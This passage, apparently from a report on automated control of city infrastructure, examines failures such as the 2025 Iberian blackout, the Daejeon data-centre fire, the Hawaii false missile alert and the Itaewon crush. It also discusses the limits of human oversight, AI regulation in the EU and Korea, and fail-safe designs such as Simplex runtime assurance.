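| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
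| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

A plant that disconnects protects itself from high voltage, but it also stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises for the plants still connected. Whether this becomes a cascade depends on how much the voltage rises each time and how close together the plants' voltage limits are. Suppose five plants disconnect at 436, 437, 438, 439 and 440 kilovolts (kV), and each disconnection adds 1.5 kV. When the voltage reaches 436 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 437.5 kV. The second plant then disconnects, which raises the voltage to 439 kV. At that level the third and fourth plants disconnect, and the resulting rise disconnects the fifth. If each disconnection added only 0.5 kV, the voltage would stop at 436.5 kV and four plants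 would keep running.

Spain's main grid had very little margin for high voltage. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV for short periods, while the rest of Europe runs lines of this kind at up to 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so a voltage at the top of the permitted range could disconnect a plant.

The panel found that protection at some plants was set below the required limits, and that other plants disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let the spike pass. Small rooftop solar systems also switched off, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them. The panel attributes the collapse to many interacting weaknesses, none of which would have caused it alone.

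Automatic load shedding worked as designed in this collapse but could not help. It is built to disconnect some customers when a grid has too little generation and its frequency falls, which restores the balance between supply and demand. The main problem here was high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further because the lines then carry less electricity.

Slow human control contributed as well. Shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage. At 12.32pm about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time. They had disconnected some of the reactors only minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip.

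Although automation deepened the collapse, the panel recommends more of it, including connecting reactors automatically and having solar and wind plants respond to voltage. It also recommends checking every plant's protection settings. An automatic reactor responds to a voltage rise by reducing it, whereas a protection relay responds only to the voltage at its own plant and can only disconnect that plant.

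### Cities without electricity

Metro de Madrid had 230 trains running and about 150,000 passengers on the network when the power failed, according to Comunidad de Madrid's *Díaz Ayuso agradece a los empleados de Metro su trabajo* (2025). Of those trains, 186 stopped in stations, where people could walk out, and 44 stopped in tunnels. Stopping a train when its power fails avoids a collision but can leave passengers stuck in a tunnel. Staff evacuated everyone, and nobody needed medical help, Periódico Avenida reported.

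Traffic lights failed too, and civilians directed traffic in Barcelona. Brito and Hatton (2025) reported in *Widespread power outage in Spain, Portugal knocks out subway networks* that most mobile networks could not carry calls or texts. Hospitals switched to generators. Internet traffic fell by 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal, according to figures from the monitoring service Cloudflare Radar reported in Offshore Technology.

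A city could lose its automatic controls and its means of warning people in the same minute. Any fallback that depends on phoning staff, or on a car contacting a remote employee, would have been unreliable that afternoon.

Communication failures also slowed the recovery. The grid operators' voice systems kept working, but those of local distributors and generators failed, which made it harder to coordinate the restart. Spain's transmission grid was restored at about 4am. The panel wants grid operators and key generators to have at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks.

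### One room, 709 systems

Services that seem unconnected can share a building. On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre for ministries and local governments. The battery was part of the servers' backup power supply. According to The Korea Daily's *Operations remain halted for 647 government systems after data center fire*, the batteries and key government servers were in the same fifth-floor room.

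The cooling failed during the fire, and the agency shut down the whole centre to protect the undamaged machines. At first count, 647 systems had stopped. The fire had destroyed 96 of them and staff had shut down the other 551 (85%), according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. The shutdown was probably sensible, since replacing overheated servers would have taken longer than restarting undamaged ones.

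Asia Business Daily's *436 Public Services Halted* reports that the public used 436 of the 647 systems directly, including the Government 24 portal and online postal services. Asia News Network also lists the 119 emergency call system among those that went offline, but does not specify which functions stopped or whether any calls went unanswered.

Recovery took weeks. The government later raised its count of affected systems to 709 and had restored 27.2% of them by 9 October (Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*). Two weeks after that, about 450 were running again, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025).

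Most of the named services handle information, and none of these reports describes a gate, pump or traffic signal that failed because of the fire. A city that runs such equipment from a shared data centre would still face the same risk. Suppose 20 city systems each lose their servers for one day a year on average. If the servers are in 20 separate buildings, the repair team usually deals with one failure at a time, but if they are all in one building, all 20 systems fail on the same day. A table of each system's reliability would not show this difference, because the average downtime is the same. To find the shared risk, the city would have to list what every system needs to keep running, including power, cooling, data links and staff, and look for needs that systems have in common.

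### When two controllers react to each other

Two city systems can also interfere with each other while both are working correctly. In an invented example, a flood closes the main road out of a city, leaving two others, Hill Road and Valley Road. Each can carry 1,500 cars an hour and already carries 500.

An evacuation controller has to move 900 cars an hour out of the flooded district. A separate traffic controller has to reroute 800 cars an hour that would normally use the main road. Both follow the same fixed rule of using whichever road is emptier, and neither has information about the other's plan.

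| Choice of road | Hill Road | Valley Road | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation on Hill, traffic on Valley | 1,400 | 1,300 | No queue |
| Both on Hill | 2,200 | 500 | Hill gets 700 too many an hour |
| Both on Valley | 500 | 2,200 | Valley gets 700 too many an hour |

At first Hill Road is slightly emptier, so both controllers choose it. If they update their routes every half hour, 350 cars are queuing by the next update and the last one faces a 14-minute wait. Both controllers detect the jam and switch to Valley Road. Hill Road clears while Valley Road fills, and half an hour later the controllers switch back. There is always a queue on one of the roads, even though together they can carry 3,000 cars an hour and only 2,700 need them.

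The delays get worse if the evacuation controller reacts to them by telling the next neighbourhood to leave early. Another 400 cars an hour would bring the total to 3,100, more than the two roads can carry together, so even a perfect split between them could no longer prevent a queue. The controller could then react to the longer delays by sending out still more people.

The simplest solution is to reserve Hill Road for the evacuation and block the traffic controller from using it. The controllers could also share their plans before acting, though this adds a data link that may fail in the same flood. More accurate traffic sensors would not help, because both controllers already have correct readings.

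There seems to be no well-documented case of two separate city controllers causing serious harm in this way. The Iberian blackout is the closest case, since hundreds of devices reacted to voltages that other devices had changed, but they all belonged to one electricity network. In San Francisco, the harm spread mostly in one direction, from the dark signals to the cars and from the cars to ambulances and buses.

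The lack of cases is weak evidence that cities are safe from this, since few of them yet have two systems that can redirect thousands of people. Such a failure would also be easy to miss, because each system's log would contain only correct decisions, like the underpass log on the night of the delayed fire engine. An investigator would have to compare both logs minute by minute to find the cause.

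## Does human oversight prevent these failures?

A person watching both Hill Road and Valley Road would probably notice after an hour or so that the two controllers keep sending everyone to the same road, and could reserve one road for the evacuation. The main argument for human oversight is that people catch problems designers did not foresee. The argument against it is that people are slow, overloaded and inclined to trust the machine. Whether oversight works depends heavily on how fast the danger grows, but speed doesn't explain every failure. Callers warned the police more than three and a half hours before the Itaewon crush of 2022.

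### The case for people

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in how people work is an indispensable asset. Engineers tend to treat this variation as a liability and try to control it through training, procedures, design and automation, but the paper argues that few of those remedies would work without it. A procedure can't cover every situation, for example, so whoever follows it has to fill the gaps.

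In some of the earlier cases, people could help because they had information the computer lacked. In 2005, two operators on Washington's metro saw trains ahead that the system had failed to detect, and braked by hand. A computer decides when to close Rotterdam's storm barrier, but the barrier relies on repair crews, who can see a jammed door, to meet its reliability target. An operator who has only the computer's own reading on a screen, like the one at Taum Sauk, can add much less.

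### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, is the classic account of how automation affects the people who supervise it. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, including the hardest one, taking over when something goes wrong.

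Automation also deprives operators of the practice they need to take manual control. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few steps, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may control the process like a novice. Operators also have to take over when the process is already behaving abnormally, which demands more skill than usual.

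A supervisor who has to step in suddenly may also not know what state the process is in, because he has no time to study it first. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Studies from 1950 found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

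Bainbridge's most serious objection is that operators have to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do. They can't do this in real time if the computer uses more data and works faster than they do, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. For instance, a traffic operator can't verify that SCOOT was right to delay a green light by 4 seconds, but can see a queue that never clears.

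Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice. The Maeslant Barrier, for example, rarely closes for a storm, and in Waasdorp's rough model its reliability depended heavily on how well its operators were trained. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them a simulator if that is impractical. She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which their successors had never done.

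Her paper is five pages long and has few numbers, and most of its examples are from factories and aircraft. But its argument doesn't depend on the technology. It applies at least as well to a learned controller, whose decisions are harder to follow than those of a fixed rule.

### Can oversight make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word.

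Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what oversight policies expect of them, so the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable without making it safer. Officials who believe that a person will catch the errors can approve an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. When it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who failed to stop it.

He wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the task and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this before the agency could use the system. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

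His cases come mostly from courts, policing and welfare, where a person reviews a prediction about someone's future and may never learn whether it was right. A flood operator is better off, because they soon see whether the forecast was correct. But the second objection applies to cities too. Kenwood High School could truthfully have told parents that trained staff checked every gun alert, and staff did check the alert correctly on the night police handcuffed Taki Allen.

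### How much do people trust the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. It leads to what Green calls omission and commission errors. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, someone follows the machine's advice even though other evidence shows it is wrong.

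According to research that Green cites, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Wrong AI output can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

People can also trust automated systems too little. Green reports that US judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing, and argues that these decisions were mostly harmful. But staff who screened child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

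The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions they were told came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A control room that lets operators accept an alarm with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it would likewise discourage them from rejecting false alarms.

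Automation bias may be weaker among professionals doing their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The four without such evidence all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Other studies of this kind did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker.

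This is encouraging, but the 13 studies differ in too many ways to show that expertise explains the result. An expert who examines one difficult case at a time also has a very different job from a control-room operator watching for a rare alarm at 4am, whose working conditions are closer to those Bainbridge described.

Help from a computer doesn't always improve the result. In one study Bainbridge cites, performance got worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people did better by hand when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Automation might therefore help a city more on a stormy night than on a quiet one.

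### Hawaii: one person and a button

On 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii warned of an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile, and the decision to send the alert was not automated. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the FCC, the US communications regulator.

The state's emergency agency was running an unannounced drill at a shift change. The outgoing supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". The incoming supervisor had misunderstood who the drill was for and was not there to oversee it. Three warning officers heard the recording, and the one at the alert terminal reported hearing only that it was not a drill.

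| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8.05am | The drill begins |
| 8.07am | The officer sends a live alert |
| 8.08am | The officer's own phone sounds the alarm |
| 8.09am | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8.12am | The agency stops further transmission, but this doesn't tell anyone the alert was false |
| 8.20am | The agency posts a correction on social media |
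| 8.30am | The agency calls the federal emergency agency about sending a correction |
| 8.45am | The correction goes out through the alert systems |

The software showed the officer a confirmation prompt that read, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The wording was the same for tests and real alerts. The prompt also could not prevent this error, because an officer who believes a missile is coming would confirm the alert.

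A second person would have helped much more. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told the US Senate on behalf of the FCC that requiring another warning officer's approval would have prevented the alert, since nobody else thought the threat was real. Hawaii's emergency management agency then introduced this requirement. It works only if the second officer judges independently. If the recording had left out the word "exercise", everyone in the room might have made the same mistake, which would be the human version of a common-cause failure.

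It was unclear at first whether the officer really believed a missile was coming, because the officer refused to speak to investigators. The FCC's final report accepted that the officer had believed it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

People noticed the error within two minutes but took another 36 to correct it properly. The agency had no procedure for a false alert and no correction ready to send. The governor was also late to share the correction on Twitter because he didn't know his password. Automated systems had passed the false alert through phones and broadcasters within seconds, as designed, so the mistake spread much faster than people could correct it.

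The case also complicates Bainbridge's advice to practise often. Hawaii ran an unusual number of unannounced drills, using the same software and passwords as for real alerts, and Wiley says the drills made an error more likely. McGinnis recommends practising in a closed test system, where pressing the wrong button can't send an alert to the public.

### Itaewon: eleven calls

The first warning call from Itaewon came at 6.34pm on 29 October 2022, and ten more followed, the last at 10.11pm. *Eleven calls warning of disaster were made to police ahead of Itaewon* reports that all of them came from in or around the alley where the crush happened. Han reports in *119 First Report Received at 10:15 AM* that about 100 more reports came in from 10.15pm.

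*Emergency calls warned police of tragedy hours before* says police gave one of the 11 calls the highest priority and seven the next highest. Both levels require officers to reach the scene as soon as possible, so eight of the calls should have brought a quick response.

The police originally said they had sent officers after four of the calls. In October 2026, a special commission reported in its interim findings that no officer had gone, as 박 writes in *"압사당할 것 같다" 11번 신고했지만…출동 '0'건*. Of the 120 police officers stationed in the area, 49 were drug detectives and none belonged to a crowd-control unit.

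A staff shortage explains only part of this. At a hearing in March 2026, a patrol team leader at the local police box blamed a lack of officers. A commissioner then showed footage of about ten officers waiting there at around 9pm. The team leader replied that a large crowd needs officers assigned in advance, which was the Seoul police's job. That was a reasonable point, but ten officers could at least have tried to stop people entering one alley. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *"파출소 탓" 미루고, '출동한 척' 꾸미고* (2026) also reports that the police box had recorded "strong dispersal measures" for a call that no officer had attended.

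A government audit found that the police had concentrated on guarding the nearby presidential office, according to KBS World's *El Gobierno concluye que el traslado de la Oficina Presidencial*. It also found that the district had sent several control-centre employees to remove leaflets criticising the president.

The people who received the warnings at Itaewon had the time and information to act, and the callers had noticed the danger without any sensors. Itaewon is therefore a poor example of people being too slow. It is also strong evidence against assuming that a person who receives a warning will act on it.

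An automated system could have used a fixed rule to dispatch officers after three calls about crushing from the same place within an hour. The calls at 8.09pm, 8.33pm and 8.53pm would have triggered it, 82 minutes before the flood of reports began. But such a rule is easy to devise in hindsight, and it would cause some needless trips on other nights. It would also have sent its order to the same officers who ignored the other orders. The rule would help only if the alarm kept going to more senior people until somebody at the alley confirmed the situation. Even then, as the Kumbh Mela showed, timely alerts may achieve little if there aren't enough officers near the danger.

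### What a three-minute review can do

In the earthquake example, 15 in 100 alarms are real. Suppose a reviewer spends three minutes on each one, rejects 90% of the false alarms and wrongly rejects 5% of the real ones.

| | False | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 85 | 15 |
| The reviewer rejects | 76.5 | 0.75 |
| The system acts on | 8.5 | 14.25 |

The system now acts about 23 times instead of 100, and 63% of those actions are justified, up from 15%. But the city fails to respond to an average of 0.75 real dangers and responds to the others three minutes late.

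As before, let F be the harm from a needless action and M the harm that a timely action prevents. Let L be the share of M that the delay makes it too late to prevent. The total costs for 100 alarms are:

Act on every alarm: 85 × F

Review first: 8.5 × F + (0.75 + 14.25 × L) × M

The next table uses invented costs in millions of dollars.

| Action | F | M | L | Act on every alarm | Review first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
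| Slow trains before an earthquake | 0.1 | 10 | 100% | 8.5 | 150.9 |
| Trains skip a station, alarm at 3 people per m² | 0.05 | 2 | 0% | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| The same, alarm at 5 people per m² | 0.05 | 2 | 100% | 4.3 | 30.4 |
| Evacuate a district hours before a storm | 10 | 500 | 0% | 850 | 460 |
| Close a storm barrier | 5 | 5,000 | 0% | 425 | 3,793 |

For earthquakes, the review does more harm than good. During the Willits earthquake, someone 100 kilometres away had at most 23 seconds of warning, so the shaking would have been over before the reviewer finished. Bainbridge made the same distinction in 1983. She wrote that an operator can shut down a process by hand if it can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A process that fails within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should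 build it.

For crowds, whether human operators can respond in time depends on the density that triggers the alarm. In the hypothetical passageway described earlier, an alarm at 3 people per square metre left enough time for a three-minute response, but an alarm at 5 did not.

Human review makes the storm barrier's results much worse, even though there are hours to spare for it. One missed surge costs as much as 1,000 needless closures, so wrongly rejecting even 5% of real alarms is far too much. At these costs, the reviewer helps only if he rejects fewer than about one real alarm in 200, which is essentially Rotterdam's argument for using a computer.

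More time can fix this if the city uses it well. Suppose two people, each as good as the first reviewer, check the barrier's alarms separately, and either can order the closure. They would miss a surge only if both were wrong, which happens 0.25% of the time. They would also approve 19% of the false alarms, but the total cost would fall to about $268 million, compared with $425 million for acting on every alarm. This calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent, which they won't be if both people read the same bad forecast.

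Hawaii needed the opposite rule, in which both people must agree, because it acted when there was no danger. But requiring two people to agree, like requiring two sensors to agree, roughly doubles the chance of wrongly rejecting a real alarm, so two-person approval isn't always safer.

### How many alarms can one person review?

If each alarm takes three minutes to review, one person can review 20 an hour without a break. The Cannes film festival cameras produced about two alarms a minute, which would have required six reviewers at all times. Washington's metro had about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, which would have taken ten full-time reviewers 400 hours in total.

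Review also gets worse as the number of alarms grows. If alarms arrive faster than the reviewer can check them, a real one waits behind the false ones, and the three minutes become ten or twenty. A reviewer who has rejected hundreds of false alarms may also start rejecting them by habit. If he wrongly rejects 20% of the real alarms instead of 5%, the city ignores three dangers out of 15. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, and a city could meet it by measuring how long its reviewers take and how many staged dangers they miss on a busy shift.

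### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system, override it, stop it in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements are more specific than most of the policies in Green's survey, but being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and a stop button is little help when the danger lasts 20 seconds.

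These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

The Act's high-risk list includes AI that ranks emergency calls or dispatches police, so it would cover software sorting the 11 Itaewon calls. The list doesn't mention cameras that count people in an alley, although an error there could be just as deadly. The Act requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, but it has no such general rule for a public warning like Hawaii's.

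The Act does not cover systems that only carry out fixed rules written by people. That excludes the Maeslant Barrier's software, the controller at Taum Sauk and the track circuits in Washington. Most of the failures described so far would not have counted as AI failures, though other laws on dams, railways and power grids may still apply.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires human supervision and risk management for "high-impact" AI, including AI used in energy supply, drinking water and the operation of transport systems. It doesn't list crowd monitoring, though the government can add uses by decree. The act defines AI by its ability to infer results with some autonomy, so it probably excludes systems that only apply a threshold, too.

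The most practical advice is a voluntary guide, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), other US agencies and their counterparts in six countries. It is meant for equipment such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic control. It concentrates on learned models and AI agents, but CISA says operators may also apply it to fixed-rule automation.

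CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings. Like Bainbridge, it warns that staff may lose the skills to run equipment by hand and that false alarms distract them. Its remedies include training people to check the AI against other sensors or their own senses, which would have exposed the error at Taum Sauk. But CISA admits that problems can escalate before operators notice them. For the fastest hazards, operators can't follow its advice to keep a human in the loop.

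| | EU AI Act | Korea's AI Basic Act | CISA's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, for critical infrastructure from December 2027 | Yes | No |
| Covers crowd cameras? | Not listed | Not named | Not mentioned |
| Covers fixed rules? | No | Probably not | Operators may apply it |
| Who is answerable? | The supplier, and the organisation using the system | Businesses that develop AI or provide services with it | Owners and operators |
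| Must anyone report failures? | Yes, serious incidents | No general duty for high-impact AI | No |

### Who answers for a failure?

Under the EU Act, the supplier must report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. This requirement partly answers Green's worry that blame will fall on the lowest-ranking employee, because the employer is now also at fault if a reviewer lacks training or authority.

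CISA says that people are ultimately responsible for safety and that organisations should decide in advance who does what. The Itaewon crowd crush shows how hard it is to settle responsibility afterwards. ABC News' *South Korean court acquits former police chief over deadly crowd crush* reports that a court acquitted Seoul's former police chief, for whom prosecutors had sought five years in prison. The later audit called for disciplinary action against 62 officials. The Korea Times' *Lee vows to leave no suspicions unresolved on 4th anniv. of Itaewon* (2026) reports that the commission's mandate now runs until September 2027, almost five years after the crush.

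A duty to report failures also depends on honest records. Investigators can compare an automatic log with video and data from other sensors, as they did for the false earthquake in Nevada. In Itaewon, the police wrote their own account of their response to the emergency calls, and it took four years to establish that nobody had gone to the scene.

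## How can a system be made to fail safely when nobody is watching?

If nobody answers an alarm, the system needs a safe state it can reach without help. A train can usually stop safely, although the blackout in Madrid left 44 trains in tunnels. Other equipment often has no single safe state. For example, closing a gate keeps out a flood but can trap a crowd. Whether the gate should be open or closed depends on the danger, and the fault that forces the choice may also have disabled the sensors that measure that danger.

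Safe failure also depends on what equipment does when it loses power. Spring-loaded brakes hold a train when the electricity fails, but a drainage pump protects a tunnel only while it runs. Engineers can add a backup battery, a second pump or a larger basin that takes longer to fill, but the tunnel can still flood if pumping stops for too long.

People may also disable a safe state that occurs too often. A flood gate on Madison Road in Cincinnati has railway-style arms that keep cars away from it, and they drop when a small transformer fails. This cautious default repeatedly blocked traffic for no reason, so staff chained the arms in October 2025, according to WVXU's *Madison Rd. flood gate failed to close due to 'mechanical malfunction'* (2026).

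### Is the reading possible?

A plausibility check compares a reading with what physics allows. Eshkofti, Sandberg and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Physics-Enhanced Fault Detection in Wastewater Pump Stations*, simulate a tank whose level follows from the water entering and leaving it:

Change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / area of the tank

If water flows into a 20-square-metre tank 0.05 cubic metres a second faster than the pumps remove it, the level must rise 15 cm in a minute. If the level sensor shows no change, either the sensor or a flow meter is wrong. This comparison can't always identify which, and a burst pipe that adds unmeasured water would look like a sensor fault.

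Different sensor faults need different checks. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) models four: random noise, a power failure that makes the reading zero, an error proportional to the true value, and drift. At an underpass, a false zero is the most dangerous, because a dead sensor gives the same reading as a dry road. Engineers often prevent this by using a current of 4 milliamps for the lowest reading and 20 for the highest, so that a current of zero always indicates a fault.

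A stuck sensor repeats one value, a fault that *Current Status and Prospects of Research on Sensor Fault Diagnosis* describes as simple to identify. But a working sensor above a dry road also repeats one value for weeks, so the fault may show only when it rains. Drift is even harder to detect. *Unsupervised anomaly detection in spatio-temporal stream network sensor data* (2024) describes how a broken lens wiper on a sensor in an Australian river could let growth build up until the readings drifted.

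### How well does fault detection work?

One of the better results comes from wastewater treatment. *Fault detection and diagnosis of the wastewater nitrate and nitrite sensors* tested a statistical method that examines several measurements together. The method missed a stuck sensor 1.9% of the time, and 3.5% of its stuck-sensor diagnoses were wrong. However, the diagnosis became steady only after 15.5 hours, a delay that may be acceptable at a treatment plant but not at an underpass.

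*A Holistic Evaluation of Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* reports that at another treatment plant, the usual fixed limits caught none of the faults studied, while several versions of a statistical method together caught all but one, a slow drift. The settings that caught most faults used a 10% significance level, which nominally flags one in ten normal readings.

*Data-Driven Calibration and Reference-Free Drift Detection for Multi-Modal Sensor Systems* shows how badly drift detection can perform. Its software detected only 2% of artificial drift in air-pressure sensors. For carbon dioxide sensors, it flagged 34% of healthy readings as drift, so an alarm was weak evidence that a sensor had drifted.

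False alarms also become more likely as sensors are added. If each of ten independent sensors has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) simulated a water network 100 times and found that the false-alarm rate was well above the 5% target with separate alarms, but close to it with a joint test that accounts for how the readings normally move together.

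### Limits, reversals and fallback modes

Some protections, such as limits on how fast a system can act, work even if nobody detects the fault. If a controller may open a reservoir valve by only 1% a minute, ten minutes of bad data can open it by at most 10%. But in a real flood, the valve would also need 100 minutes to open fully. Rate limits suit equipment that seldom needs to move quickly, such as traffic signals, whose timings SCOOT shifts by a few seconds.

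Reversible actions, such as lowering a barrier, are safer to automate than irreversible ones, such as releasing drinking water into a river. Even a reversible action does harm if the system keeps switching back and forth around one threshold. Eshkofti and colleagues explain that pump stations avoid this by setting the water level that starts a pump higher than the level that stops it.

When parts fail, a system can also switch to a simpler mode. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes that traffic signals revert to fixed timings with a pedestrian phase in every cycle, and that power grids rotate power cuts while sparing clinics and lifts. It also recommends that cities first test these modes in drills and simulations. Each simpler mode uses less information, so a fixed timing plan will give pedestrians their turn but won't adapt to an evacuation. The plan also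 has to be stored in the roadside controller, as in Dublin.

### A simple controller that overrules a learned one

Voting among three copies of a learned model achieves little, because they would all make the same mistake. The Simplex architecture instead combines different controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second when necessary. This is a form of runtime assurance, the practice of checking a system while it operates and overriding it if it becomes unsafe.

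Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of protection because nobody can yet fully verify realistic learned systems.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch from the learned controller to the safe one. For example, a learned controller might adjust the outlet valve of a storm basin that overflows at 3 metres. The safe controller opens the valve fully, which takes five minutes, and in the worst storm the water rises 4 cm a minute while the valve opens. The monitor must therefore switch at 2.8 metres or lower. At 2.9 metres the basin hasn't overflowed, but the safe controller can no longer prevent an overflow in that storm. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes confusing safe states with recoverable ones as a common error. It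 also requires the safe controller to have more power over the equipment than the learned one, because otherwise it can't undo what the learned one did.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies Simplex to mobile robots that follow a path, a much simpler problem than a city's drainage. It reports that the system stayed safe when faults were introduced, and that Simplex protected a controller trained by imitating examples. It also notes that a system can use its high-performance controller only in conditions from which engineers have proved that the safe controller can recover.

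Simplex also depends on its sensors. If the only gauge reads a metre too low, the learned controller, the monitor and the safe controller will all let the basin overflow. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) says designers should report which sensors the protection needs and how long it takes to act.

Engineers may also have to repeat the safety argument when they replace the learned controller, despite the promise that they would not. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft, argues that a widely used way of certifying these systems creates this problem. For example, suppose engineers tuned the basin's monitor on data from an old controller that never filled the basin above 2 metres. If a new controller fills it to 2.7 metres, the monitor would have to work at levels nobody had tested.

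### Independent shutdown and trial operation

An independent shutdown has its own sensor, power supply and connection to the equipment. The UK safety regulator, HSE, recommends different technologies, physical separation and separate maintenance procedures, and prefers simple devices to complex ones. Its sensor can still be in the wrong place, as the backup probes were at Taum Sauk. An independent shutdown also helps only if stopping the equipment is safe.

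Before giving a system control, a city can run it on live readings and record what it would have done, while staff or the old system stay in charge. A few months of this will reveal most of the common false alarms, but learning about missed dangers takes much longer. By the same arithmetic as for the Maeslant Barrier, showing that a system misses fewer than 1% of floods would take about 300 floods without a miss, or a century at three a year. The trial also can't show whether a barrier would move on command, because the system doesn't operate it during the trial.

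In Cincinnati, an annual test in October 2025 showed that staff could close the Madison Road gate manually, but they had never tested the automatic sequence. Under a fixed rule, the system was supposed to lower the arms when the creek reached an elevation of 539.5 feet and close the gate at 540 feet. On 17 July 2026, the creek passed 540 feet, apparently for the first time since the gate was installed in 2008, and the gate stayed open. The water had risen too fast for anyone to close it by hand, WVXU reports. The city blamed a mechanical malfunction and said that the arms, which had been chained, had not caused it.

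A city official said the automatic sequence could not be tested without a real flood. But within days the city tested it by simulating a high water level, and the gate failed again. The same test a year earlier might have revealed the fault.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers can specify how reliable such a protection has to be using the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The figures in the table come from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

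| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The middle column is for protections that rarely have to act, such as a flood barrier, and the last column is for those that operate continuously, such as the unit that prevents conflicting green lights. By these figures, the Maeslant Barrier's current requirement of 1 in 100 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

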